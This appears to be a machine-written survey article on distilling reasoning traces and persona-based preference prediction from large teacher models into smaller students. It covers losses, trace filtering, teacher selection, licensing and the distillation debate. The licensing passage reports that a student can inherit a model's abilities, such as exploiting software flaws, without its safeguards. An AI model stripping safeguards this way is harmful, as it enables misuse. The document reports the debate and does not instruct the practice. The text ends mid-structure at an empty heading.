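# Distilling reasoning traces and persona-conditioned behaviour from large teacher models into smaller students

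## Teachers, students, reasoning traces and personas

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually much smaller. Most current work applies the method to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The teacher writes out its reasoning on many thousands of questions, and the student learns to produce similar text. In a newer variant, the teacher reasons from a description of a person, and the student learns to predict what that person will prefer or do.

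### Language models and reasoning traces

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in existing text. After training on enough text, the model's probabilities are good enough to write with. For everything a chatbot writes, software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

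A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of calculating how much more carpet someone needs for a room 11 feet long and 15 feet wide if she already has 16 square feet. A model can write that the area is 11 × 15 = 165 square feet, then subtract 16 and answer 149. The trace helps because the model computes each token from the text so far, including its own earlier steps, so once it has written "165" it only has to subtract.

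In 2022, the usual way to get a reasoning trace was to prompt the model for one. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, added "Let's think step by step" after the question. Reasoning models built since then write much longer traces without being asked, with markers before and after the trace to separate it from the answer.

### Why anyone wants the small model

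Cost is the usual reason. Hsieh and colleagues put the memory needed to serve a 175-billion-parameter model at 350 gigabytes or more, far beyond an ordinary graphics card, and a company that rents access to a large model typically pays by the token. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) prices both options for one set of automated decisions. The teacher costs about $1.90 to $7.70 per 1,000 decisions, and a fine-tuned student with 8 billion parameters about $0.19 to $0.38. The student's price assumes a GPU that is busy all the time, though, and a project with little traffic may never earn back its hardware. In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), the cheaper system saves about 11 cents per 1,000 queries, so a $500 graphics card pays for itself after some 4.71 million of them. (The student there is a tiny predictor for tables and not a language model, but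 anyone planning a project can do the same sum.)

A small model also needs less computation per token, so it usually answers faster, but long traces can cancel this advantage. In the *AgentFloor* (2026) tests, a 32-billion-parameter model with reasoning switched on took 89.8 seconds per task it passed, about 2.2 times as long as OpenAI's GPT-5, and it passed fewer tasks (48% against 61%).

A small model can also protect privacy, because it can run offline on the user's own machine and send nothing to an outside company. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) lists this advantage but warns that logs, poor disk security and telemetry can still leak the data. Privacy matters more than usual in persona work, where the input is somebody's history. Apple puts privacy at the core of its newest family of models, which includes a 3-billion-parameter model that runs on the device. According to *Large-Model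 AI for Apple Devices*, the whole family was distilled from unspecified Google Gemini models.

### From soft targets to DeepSeek-R1

The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They trained a small classifier to match the probabilities of a large one. These "soft targets" carry more information than the right answer alone. A good image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a small chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot, and the ratio between those two errors shows how the large model generalises. To make such small probabilities count in training, Hinton and colleagues divided the raw scores z by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities q:

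q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Setting the softmax temperature T above 1 flattens the teacher's probability distribution over possible outputs. On a test of handwritten digits, a large teacher network made 67 errors, and a smaller network trained without the teacher made 146. When the smaller network was trained to match the teacher's flattened probabilities, called soft targets, it made 74 errors.

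Text is harder, because the number of possible output sequences is astronomical. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, a paper on machine translation, Kim and Rush (2016) replaced the teacher's distribution over all possible translations with a single translation, roughly the most probable one, and trained the student on that. Their best student ran 10 times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality, even though in one of their measurements the single translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. This method also lets a student learn from the teacher's text alone, which is all that some companies sell access to.

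Researchers next added the teacher's written reasoning to the student's training data. Hsieh and colleagues trained the student on two separate tasks, one to produce the answer and one to produce the rationale (their word for the trace), so that when deployed it can skip the rationale and generate fewer tokens. On one benchmark, a student of 770 million parameters outscored the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM while using 80% of the available training data. Ho and colleagues trained the student to write the trace first and then the answer. The teacher generates traces, a filter drops those whose final answer is wrong, and the student trains on the rest. On a set of arithmetic word problems, a student of 6.7 billion parameters scored 5% when only prompted to reason and 33% after this training. With up to 64 different traces per question, it reached 53%, compared with the teacher's 79%.

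In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used much the same method at a far larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained mostly by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for correct answers. DeepSeek then used about 800,000 samples to fine-tune six open models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Roughly 600,000 of the samples are reasoning traces, most of them on mathematics and code. DeepSeek generated several traces per question with an intermediate version of the model and kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 samples cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and come partly from the training data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The samples average 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion.

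DeepSeek trained the students with supervised fine-tuning alone, without reinforcement learning. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the smallest student solved 28.9% of the problems at the first attempt, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o solved 9.3%. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6%. DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning directly on a Qwen model of that size for more than 10,000 steps, and that model solved 47.0%.

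### The fine-tuning loss

Supervised fine-tuning is the same next-token training as before, on a chosen set of examples. The quantity it tries to make small, the loss, is

L = −Σ log p(r, y | x)

Here x is the full input, including the question, r is the teacher's trace and y is the answer. p(r, y | x) is the probability that the student, with its current parameters, assigns to that exact trace followed by that exact answer, given x. The sum runs over all the training examples. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or positive, and training reduces it.

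As a small example, suppose the question x is "2 + 2 + 3 = ?" and the teacher wrote three tokens, the trace "4", "+3" and then the answer "7". Suppose the student gives "4" a probability of 0.5 after the question, "+3" a probability of 0.8 after the question and "4", and "7" a probability of 0.9 after the question and the full trace. The probability of the whole sequence is the product, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the loss is −log 0.36, about 1.02 with natural logarithms. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the loss is the sum of a term for each token: 0.69 for "4", 0.22 for "+3" and 0.11 for "7". The first token contributes most of the loss, so training can reduce the loss most by raising that token's probability. If the probability of "4" rises to 0.9 and the others don't change, the loss falls to 0.43.

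The loss rewards only the token that the teacher wrote. A student that added 2 and 3 first and started with "5" would be taking a valid approach, but training lowers the probability of "5" along with that of every wrong token. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with matching the teacher's full set of probabilities, which allows for such alternatives. During training, the student also continues only from the teacher's tokens, never from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation removes this mismatch by having the teacher score text that the student wrote.

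The formula also does not distinguish between trace and answer. The mathematics samples in *DeepSeek-R1* average about 6,100 tokens, and the final answer is usually only a handful of them. Nearly all of the training therefore goes into imitating how the teacher writes, and the student can learn the teacher's biases along with its method.

### Personas and the preference task

Suppose a chatbot service sometimes shows a user two replies and records which one he picks. When he asked how to descale a kettle, he picked a three-line reply over a full page. When he asked for a lasagne recipe, he picked the one without an introduction. But when he asked whether to refinance his mortgage, he picked the longer reply, which had worked figures. Today he asks whether to repot his fig tree. Reply A tells him in two sentences to wait until spring, then go up one pot size. Reply B covers root growth, soil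 mixes and the signs of a cramped pot under four headings. Which one will he choose?

This is the preference task. A persona is a description of the person. For this man, it might be: "Wants quick practical instructions. Reads at length only when money is at stake." Someone can write it by hand, or a model can infer it from the history. Persona conditioning means putting the description into the model's input so that the prediction depends on it. Reply A seems the more likely choice given this persona, but reply B would seem more likely if the persona described a keen gardener.

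The loss stays the same. The input x now contains the new question, both replies, and either the persona or the history. The teacher's argument about what this man would like is r, and y is a single letter. *OmniSimulator* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss to train a user simulator, which predicts what a given user will do or say next. Its data come from a short-video platform, and y can also be a number or a sentence that the user types.

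*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) defines the preference task formally. Each user has a hidden function R that gives every reply a value, and the recorded choice is the sign of R(first reply) − R(second reply). A personalised reward model estimates R from the user's earlier choices, often only 5 to 15 pairs. Its score is the share of new pairs in which it picks the same reply as the user.

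This differs from mathematics, first in how answers are checked. For its reasoning model, DeepSeek could compare final results with known ones by a fixed rule and run programs against test cases. For the fig tree, the only check is which reply the man clicked, and no expert can overrule his choice or prove it in advance by argument. This check is also easy to pass by luck. A nonsensical trace that picks between two replies is right about half the time, but it will rarely reach the right answer on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ho and colleagues had already warned that a correct final answer does not guarantee a correct rationale, especially on multiple-choice questions.

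The click may also be partly due to chance. Perhaps the man was in a hurry, or reply A happened to be on the left. Ryan and colleagues call such a choice an uncertain observation of the true preference, although in their formula, read literally, the reply with the higher value always wins. The older Bradley–Terry model, a common basis for reward models, instead gives the first reply a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))) of being chosen, where R₁ and R₂ are the values of the two replies. If those values are nearly equal, each reply has a roughly 50% chance.

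The size of the chance part in chatbot replies is hard to estimate, but surveys give some idea. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) uses answers that the same people gave to the same questions on two occasions. Of the variance in how far each person's answers departed from the item mean (the average answer to a question), 61.2% was stable between the two occasions. That is the most any predictor could explain, however good its description of the person, whereas a mathematics test has no such ceiling apart from errors in the answer key.

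Nothing records why he chose the kettle reply. He may have preferred it because it was short, or because it recommended vinegar and he had some in the cupboard. Ryan and colleagues point out that, without further feedback, it is difficult to know whether a reply's content or its presentation decided the choice. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about their platform, whose logs record the user's actions but not the fatigue, mood or passing interest behind them. A reader can check a mathematical trace line by line, and any valid route will do, but a trace about the fig tree is a guess at one man's motives. That guess can be wrong even when the trace ends in the right letter.

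This may partly explain why reasoning helps less here than in mathematics, where it helps a great deal. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 79.8% on AIME 2024 for a model that writes long traces, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. When Chen and colleagues switched on the built-in reasoning of several Qwen3 models, their scores at predicting users barely changed, and in some cases fell. The traces were mostly generic justifications and shallow guesses.

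## Collecting and filtering traces from the teacher

To build a student's training set, developers choose questions and a teacher, sample several traces per question, check the answers, remove duplicates and test questions, and put the remaining traces into the student's format. OpenThoughts, a community project that publishes its datasets, has tested these steps one at a time. In the project's paper *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,000 experiments on mathematics, code and science. In each, they varied one step, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them and compared its scores on eight tests. The project's newest release covers agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer over many turns. Its paper, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), reports more than 100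 similar experiments with 10,000 examples each.

### Choosing the questions

With the same teacher and the same number of examples, students trained on the best source of code questions averaged 38.8 across the eight tests, and those trained on the worst averaged 21.6. Whether people or a language model wrote the questions made no consistent difference. The two best mathematics sources, one written by a language model and the other by people, produced students that scored 58.8 and 58.5 on mathematics. Raoof and colleagues found a wider spread among 95 sources of tasks. On a test of fixing software bugs, their student solved 32% of the problems after training on the best source and none after training on the worst.

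Mixing in many more sources lowered scores. Guha and colleagues got an average of 41.3 from the two best code sources and 36.4 from the best sixteen. Agents needed a little more variety. A student trained on the single best source fixed bugs well but did poorly on other tasks, and a mix of two or four sources did better overall. In the largest training runs, repeating the top few sources brought smaller and smaller gains, so Raoof and colleagues added new ones. A new project can start with a few good sources and look for others when the questions run out.

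Most sources contain more questions than it is practical to have answered, so the next step is to select some. For code, Guha and colleagues did best by having a small model, GPT-4o-mini, rate each question's difficulty and keeping the hardest. For mathematics, they did best by keeping the questions to which a small model wrote the longest replies. This gave an average score of 41.9, against 35.6 for selection by a conventional text classifier. Raoof and colleagues also selected tasks by reply length, using GPT-5, and scored 17.4, against 14.1 for tasks picked at random. But the tasks with the shortest GPT-5 replies also beat the random ones, at 16.0, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation and some of the gain may be noise. They also had a model rewrite tasks to make them harder, which did not help.

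### Choosing the teacher

The model with the highest scores is often the wrong teacher. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, although QwQ-32B scores lower on the same tests. Raoof and colleagues also found that the strongest agent was not necessarily the best teacher. One likely reason is that students learn more easily from some traces than from others.

Trace length matters too. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, gave the same questions to two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and gpt-oss-120B, and collected 283,335 correct traces from the first and 281,911 from the second. The gpt-oss traces were about half as long, but the students trained on them scored as high or higher in all seven pairs of runs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student, for instance, reached 70.4% with the gpt-oss traces and 65.7% with the Qwen traces. This may be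 partly because small students that copied the Qwen teacher's long style more often hit the 8,192-token limit before giving an answer.

The safest way to choose a teacher is to run a pilot that collects a few thousand traces from each candidate, trains one student on each set, and compares the students on the project's own task. Each 10,000-example run in *OpenThoughts-Agent* took 160 GPU-hours with an 8-billion-parameter student. A project that pools traces from several teachers should label each trace with its source, so that it can later remove the traces of any teacher that turns out to have a bad habit or an unsuitable licence.

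### Sampling traces and checking answers

DeepSeek used rejection sampling, drawing several traces per question and keeping the correct ones. Griot and colleagues sent all their questions to the teacher at once. A program then looked for the final answer in each response, using cues such as a box around the result or the words "the answer is", and compared it with the known answer. They resubmitted the questions the teacher got wrong, up to a fixed number of times.

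Suppose the teacher answers a certain question correctly with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. All N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(at least one accepted trace) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.3 and N = 8, the chance of getting at least one correct trace is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 0.94. A teacher that usually fails a question can therefore still supply a usable trace for it. But the formula applies to each question separately, so using a teacher's average accuracy as p can give the wrong result. If a teacher always solves three questions in ten and never solves the other seven, its average accuracy is also 0.3, but eight tries per question yield correct traces for only 30% of the questions.

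This procedure tilts the dataset towards easy questions. If the teacher tries 1,000 easy questions (p = 0.9 chance of a correct trace) and 1,000 hard ones (p = 0.05) eight times each, it produces on average 7,200 correct traces for the easy questions and 400 for the hard ones. Hard questions then make up about 5% of the dataset, although they were half of the list. Keeping at most one trace per question leaves about 1,000 easy and 337 hard traces, which raises the hard share to 25%. Raising it further takes many more tries, because a hard question needs 59 for a 95% chance of at least one correct trace. On average, the teacher writes 20 traces for each correct one on a hard question, compared with 1.1 on an easy question.

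Real teachers show the same spread in accuracy. In *Compress-Distill*, the Qwen teacher's accuracy was 99.0% on simple arithmetic problems and 68.2% on GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. A filter for correct answers therefore removes almost none of the arithmetic traces but up to about a third of the science traces, which are also the longest (18,734 characters on average, against 1,750 for arithmetic). Picking hard questions at the start, as OpenThoughts does, helps counteract the bias toward easy questions, as does capping the number of traces per question and using the saved attempts on hard ones. Some projects give the teacher the answer and ask for a trace that leads to it, but the trace then justifies a known answer instead of recording an attempt to find it.

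Lucky guesses are a separate problem with multiple-choice questions, which make up about 97% of those in *Compress-Distill*. A teacher that guesses at random among four options has a 90% chance of producing at least one "correct" trace in eight tries. With two options, as in the preference task, the chance is 99.6%, so eight tries will nearly always produce a trace that picks the reply the man with the fig tree chose, however bad the reasoning. Counting how many of the eight traces agree with his choice is more informative. If only four do, the teacher is doing no better than random guessing.

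It is unclear whether checking answers helps at all. Guha and colleagues tried many filters, including verification by a language model and majority votes among the teacher's answers, and none improved the student significantly. Perhaps the filters mainly removed hard questions, which the earlier steps had been designed to find. A student may also learn from a long mathematical trace even if its final answer is wrong. I would not expect that to carry over to preferences, because a student can learn little else from a short argument that the man would choose reply B when he in fact chose reply A.

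### Duplicates, test questions and format

Large question sources overlap, so a project usually removes exact copies and sometimes near-copies. Guha and colleagues found no clear trend in which kind of removal worked best. They also compared one, four and sixteen traces per question at the same total dataset size. For science, all nine combinations of removal method and trace count scored between 34.2 and 36.2. Ryan Marten gave a rounded version of the comparison in a talk written up by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, saying that 30,000 questions with one trace each did about as well as 1,875 questions with sixteen traces each. A project can therefore enlarge its dataset by sampling more traces per question when good questions are scarce.

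The final OpenThoughts3 dataset has 1.2 million examples, with QwQ-32B as the teacher. The 7-billion-parameter student trained on it averaged 55.3 over twelve tests, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's student of the same size.

Test questions have to be removed from the training data, because a student that has seen them can score well from memory. Guha and colleagues removed every example that closely resembled a question in their tests. They also set four tests aside, including AIME 2025, and ran them only after the experiments had ended, because picking the best of 1,000 experiments partly selects for whatever happens to suit the tests used to compare them.

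Each example then goes into the student's chat format, with the question as the user's turn and the trace, enclosed in its markers, before the answer. The markers differ between model families, and testing should use the same format as training.

### Who may use which traces

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B or gpt-oss-120B, can read its full traces, and the model's licence determines what they may do with them. *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, counts distillation under a permissive open licence as authorised, along with a company's distillation of its own models.

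Closed providers typically hide the full trace (OpenAI shows users only a summary), and they restrict how customers may use the visible output. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from using its models or their outputs to produce training material for models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for its own. The ban covers scores, rankings and the selection of training data as well as text. A project that copied the OpenThoughts recipe today, using GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5 to pick the questions, could break this rule even if every trace came from an open teacher.

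Research and evaluation remain allowed within these limits, and a customer's contract can contain exceptions. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI offers distillation tools to enterprise customers. The wording of the limits leaves some doubt about whether a small model that only predicts people's choices is a "substitute". It looks more like one if it replaces an OpenAI model that used to do the same job. OpenAI's privacy rules are also relevant to persona projects, because they forbid evaluating or classifying individuals by their personal traits or social behaviour, including profiling. A project in doubt can ask for written permission or use an open teacher, though using an open teacher does not settle whether the project complies with privacy law.

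The main argument for such limits is safety. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a student can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on the day the new rules took effect, makes the same argument. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), the company's examples are finding software flaws, which helps attackers as well as defenders, and assisting with biology research, which could also help someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. A student with these abilities may answer such requests even if the original model refuses them.

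Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, an essay by one of the builders of the open Olmo models, argues against treating all distillation as an attack. Distillation is standard practice. Nvidia's Nemotron models are distilled in large part from Chinese open-weight models, and the Olmo models from a mix of open and closed ones. Closed providers' terms were long a grey area, and companies rarely enforced them. The essay predicts that Western academics and small companies would suffer most if lawmakers cracked down on the whole technique, or on the Chinese open models that partly depend on it. It accepts that developers may keep reasoning traces hidden. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to the hiding as well, because users pay for those tokens and need them to notice when an agent is going wrong.

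Enforcement is no longer lax. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its new methods have cut the data illicit distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The safety argument is strong for abilities such as hacking but weak for a student that learns only which of two replies somebody will pick. Commercial interest seems to better explain a rule broad enough to cover harmless substitutes.

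### Full traces, summaries and answers alone

To support its case, OpenAI had one of its strongest models do coding and defensive security tasks, then trained two copies of the same student, one on the summaries that users can see and the other on the full traces. Both students then had a little reinforcement learning. With the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens, the student trained on full traces scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and the student trained on summaries scored 26.2%. On SEC-bench Pro, another security test, they scored 38.4% and 30.6%, respectively. Before the reinforcement learning, their scores were 20.3% and 13.9% on ExploitBench and 13.3% and 1.5% on SEC-bench Pro.

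The order reversed with a small budget of about 16,000 tokens, where the student with summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the other scored 13.6%. This may be because a student that has learned to reason at length runs out of tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing that hidden traces are valuable, and it tested only one starting model in one field. It plans to repeat the comparison with other students and training methods.

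*Compress-Distill* provides broader evidence, using open teachers. Griot and colleagues had two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, rewrite each correct trace more briefly while keeping the essential steps. The shortened traces averaged between 8.6% and 21.0% of the original character count. The 48 main training runs covered both teachers, four students, and training with full, shortened or no traces. Some runs updated all of the student's parameters, and others used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. The table gives overall accuracy with the Qwen teacher.

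| Student and method | Full traces | Shortened by Llama | Shortened by Ministral | Answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion, LoRA | 52.8% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, LoRA | 65.7% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion, LoRA | 86.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 78.1% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion, all parameters | 81.5% | 76.9% | 75.4% | not run |

Full traces gave the highest accuracy for every student, method and teacher. Shortened traces contained 12 to 30% as many training tokens as full traces, made training 2.0 to 7.6 times as fast and led to students whose own reasoning was 3 to 19 times shorter. They lowered the 9-billion-parameter student's accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points. Shortening traces is reasonable for a service that must answer quickly, unless accuracy matters more than speed.

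Truncating the original traces to the length of Ministral's rewrites usually worked less well than using the rewrites, especially for the smaller students. But the truncated traces gave a lower training loss in every configuration, so training loss can't be used to choose the data. Training on answers alone worked worst. When Griot and colleagues updated all the parameters this way, the smallest student's accuracy fell to 0.1%, and it kept generating text until it hit the token limit on nearly every question. This result reflects a breakdown in training, so it is weak evidence of how much traces help.

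All of these tests have right answers, and many need intermediate results, like the 165 square feet in the carpet problem. A trace about which replies someone prefers has fewer such results, so full traces may add less in persona work, though nobody tested that here.

### Fine-tuning a reasoning model on data without traces

Persona projects often start with a log of choices but no reasoning traces. The simplest plan is to fine-tune a small reasoning model directly on the log. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, tested how fine-tuning without traces affects a model's reasoning. They fine-tuned four reasoning models, of 7 or 8 billion parameters, on chemistry questions whose answers came with an explanation but no marked trace. During training, they counted how often each model still wrote a complete, non-empty trace before its answer.

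For two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, that share fell to 0% on chemistry while accuracy rose to between 50 and 57%, so anyone checking only accuracy would have missed the problem. The damage also spread to other subjects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace for only 60% of the questions, and its accuracy was 80%. When it wrote a valid trace, its accuracy was 98%. Part of that gap may be because the model still reasoned on the easier problems, but the missing traces probably also led to some wrong answers.

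When a training example has no reasoning trace, it can include an empty pair of markers before the answer or omit the markers, and the choice can make a large difference. Llama-R1-8B, one of DeepSeek's distilled students, still produced valid traces on 71% of the chemistry questions when trained with empty markers, but on none when trained without them. Qwen3-8B did better on GSM8K when trained without markers, although it uses the empty pair by default.

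One remedy is to mask the empty trace, leaving it out of the loss so that training doesn't reward the model for writing nothing. This preserved many more traces in three of the four models, but Qwen3-8B lost some accuracy, peaking at 44 to 47% in chemistry. The same model reached 55% when Twist and colleagues instead had GPT-5-mini write traces for the training data. With the teacher's traces, Llama-R1-8B also wrote valid traces almost every time on all three tests. Olmo-3-7B, however, completed a valid trace on only 22% of the GSM8K questions, fewer than with either form of masking, mostly because it broke off before the end. Projects should count valid traces separately from correct answers, whichever remedy they use.

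## Training the student on traces it can learn from

After collecting correct traces, developers must choose which ones suit the student, because a trace that helps a large model may not help a small one. They must also decide whether to train the student only on text the teacher wrote (off-policy) or also on the student's own text, with the teacher scoring each token (on-policy).

### Small students and long traces

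In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama students on traces for 7,500 competition mathematics questions. They compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that often goes back over its steps, with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size. They also compared traces from Qwen2.5 models with 72 and 3 billion parameters. The table gives average scores over five mathematics tests for eight of the students.

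| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
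| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better when trained on short traces, and every larger one did better when trained on long traces. Teacher size mattered less to the small students. Only the three with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer learned more from the small teacher, one of them by just 0.8 points. Missing knowledge may be part of the reason small students do worse with long traces, since a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics lost much less from them than the general model of that size. Li, Yue and colleagues got their best result for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, 45.9, by mixing one long trace with every four short ones.

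Much of this depends on the experimental settings. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran the Qwen experiments with the original code and data and tested each student before distillation. Distillation lowered the student's score in most configurations. These students were already good at mathematics, and the new traces may have overwritten some of that ability. The 2025 scores therefore largely reflect how much each set of traces harmed the student.

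Li, Yue and colleagues also removed a strong teacher's main advantage by keeping only questions that both teachers in a comparison had solved. This excluded the stronger teacher's extra traces, which were mostly for harder questions. Some of their students were also larger than the teacher, which would not make sense if the goal were to save money.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then ran a more realistic test. They picked 15 of the 23 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, choosing those on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 percentage points. Each student was smaller than its teacher and trained on all of the teacher's correct traces. In the comparison of teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, and on eight of those the smallest students still tended to learn more from the smaller teacher. In the comparison of short and long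 traces, distillation reliably helped on ten tasks, and the smallest students tended to learn more from short traces on only two of those.

The gap exists, but it varies by task, and a strong enough teacher can outweigh it. On the two tasks where the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.9 times as many correct traces, its students did at least as well at every size. These results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so a 5-point difference on one task could easily be luck.

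A project should therefore test the student before distillation, and drop the plan if the traces don't improve it. If one teacher solves about 1.3 times as many questions as another, it is probably the better choice. If two teachers are about equal and the student has 3 billion parameters or fewer, the teacher that writes shorter traces is worth trying. But shortening a teacher's traces afterwards lowered accuracy in tests by Griot and colleagues. Mixtures of long and short traces are also worth trying, but each run should use the same number of training updates. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that one published remedy for the gap had seemed to work largely because the student was updated fewer times under its settings.

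### Testing a trace on the student

Prefix recovery, which Li, Guo and colleagues introduced in September 2026, tests individual traces before any training. The developer takes a trace that reached the right answer, shows the student the first 25% of it, lets the student write the rest four times, and checks each final answer. The same happens with the first 50% and the first 75%. The score is the share of the 12 continuations that end correctly:

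R = (c₂₅ + c₅₀ + c₇₅) / 12

Here c₂₅, c₅₀ and c₇₅ are the numbers of correct endings out of four after the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the trace. Suppose a student succeeds once after 25%, twice after 50% and four times after 75%. Then R = 7/12, or about 0.58. This pattern suggests that the difficulty is in an early step, since the student can finish once the trace includes that step. A student that fails every time at all three points can't use the trace, even when most of it is already written.

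Li, Guo and colleagues measured recovery on the same 1,000 mathematics traces for Qwen3 students of three sizes. They chose half of the traces because an earlier measurement had marked them as hard for the student, and matched them in length with the easier half. Average recovery rose from 71.0% for the student with 0.6 billion parameters to 85.5% at 1.7 billion and 91.9% at 4 billion. On the hard half, it rose from 48.0% for the smallest student to 84.8% for the largest, while on the easier half even the smallest reached 94.0%. A correct trace can therefore suit one student and not another, and length alone does not explain the gap between the hard and easier traces.

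The check needs only a small model and a way to verify answers, but its value for choosing data is unproven. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest rewriting low-scoring traces or splitting them into smaller steps, but did not train students on a dataset revised this way. The score is also less informative for preferences, because a student that guesses between two replies will recover half of the traces, and the first 75% of an argument about the man with the fig tree may already reveal which reply he chose.

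### Rewriting traces for the student

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) replaces the teacher's traces with new ones in the style of the student's own model family. Wang fine-tuned a Qwen model on real traces from Qwen3.8-Max to write a trace from a question and its answer, and trained a second model to tell the generated traces from real ones. The new traces are post-hoc rationales, because the model that writes them has already seen the answer.

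The main comparison used 5,000 coding examples with answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 68.3% on the programming test HumanEval+ after training on the rewritten traces and 64.6% after training on the original ones. On MBPP+, another programming test, it scored 59.5% and 52.4%, respectively. Wang suspects that a familiar style is easier to learn from.

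The HumanEval+ result is weak evidence for this. Wang ran each version once, and the student with the original traces scored 66.5% at step 600, 33.5% at step 1,200 and 64.6% at the end. With swings that large, a final gap of 3.7 points means little. The MBPP+ result is more convincing because the rewritten traces led at all five checkpoints. But style can't make up for weaker answers, since a student trained on Qwen3.8-Max's own traces and answers, which were in the family style by definition, scored only 47.0% on HumanEval+ and 24.6% on MBPP+. Wang's paper also advertises a service that supplies such traces.

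Wang argues that the method breaks no provider's terms. But OpenAI's current rules cover answers as well as traces, so anyone who wants to try rewriting should use an open teacher.

*Enhancing Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation through Error-Aware Self-Reflection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ORION, a method that adapts the teacher's traces to the student's mistakes rather than its style. The student refines the traces based on its own reasoning errors, then trains on the refined versions. If it tends to get 11 × 15 wrong in the carpet problem, for example, the refined trace could spell out that multiplication. ORION beat every method it was compared with by more than 2% on several mathematics tests.

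No study has compared prefix recovery, TraceForge and ORION on the same data. It makes sense to try prefix recovery first, because it requires no training and shows whether there is a problem to fix. ORION then seems a more direct remedy than a change of style, since it starts from the student's own errors. TraceForge needs two extra models and several rounds of training, which is a lot of work for a gain measured in only one run.

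### Why teacher text alone leaves a gap

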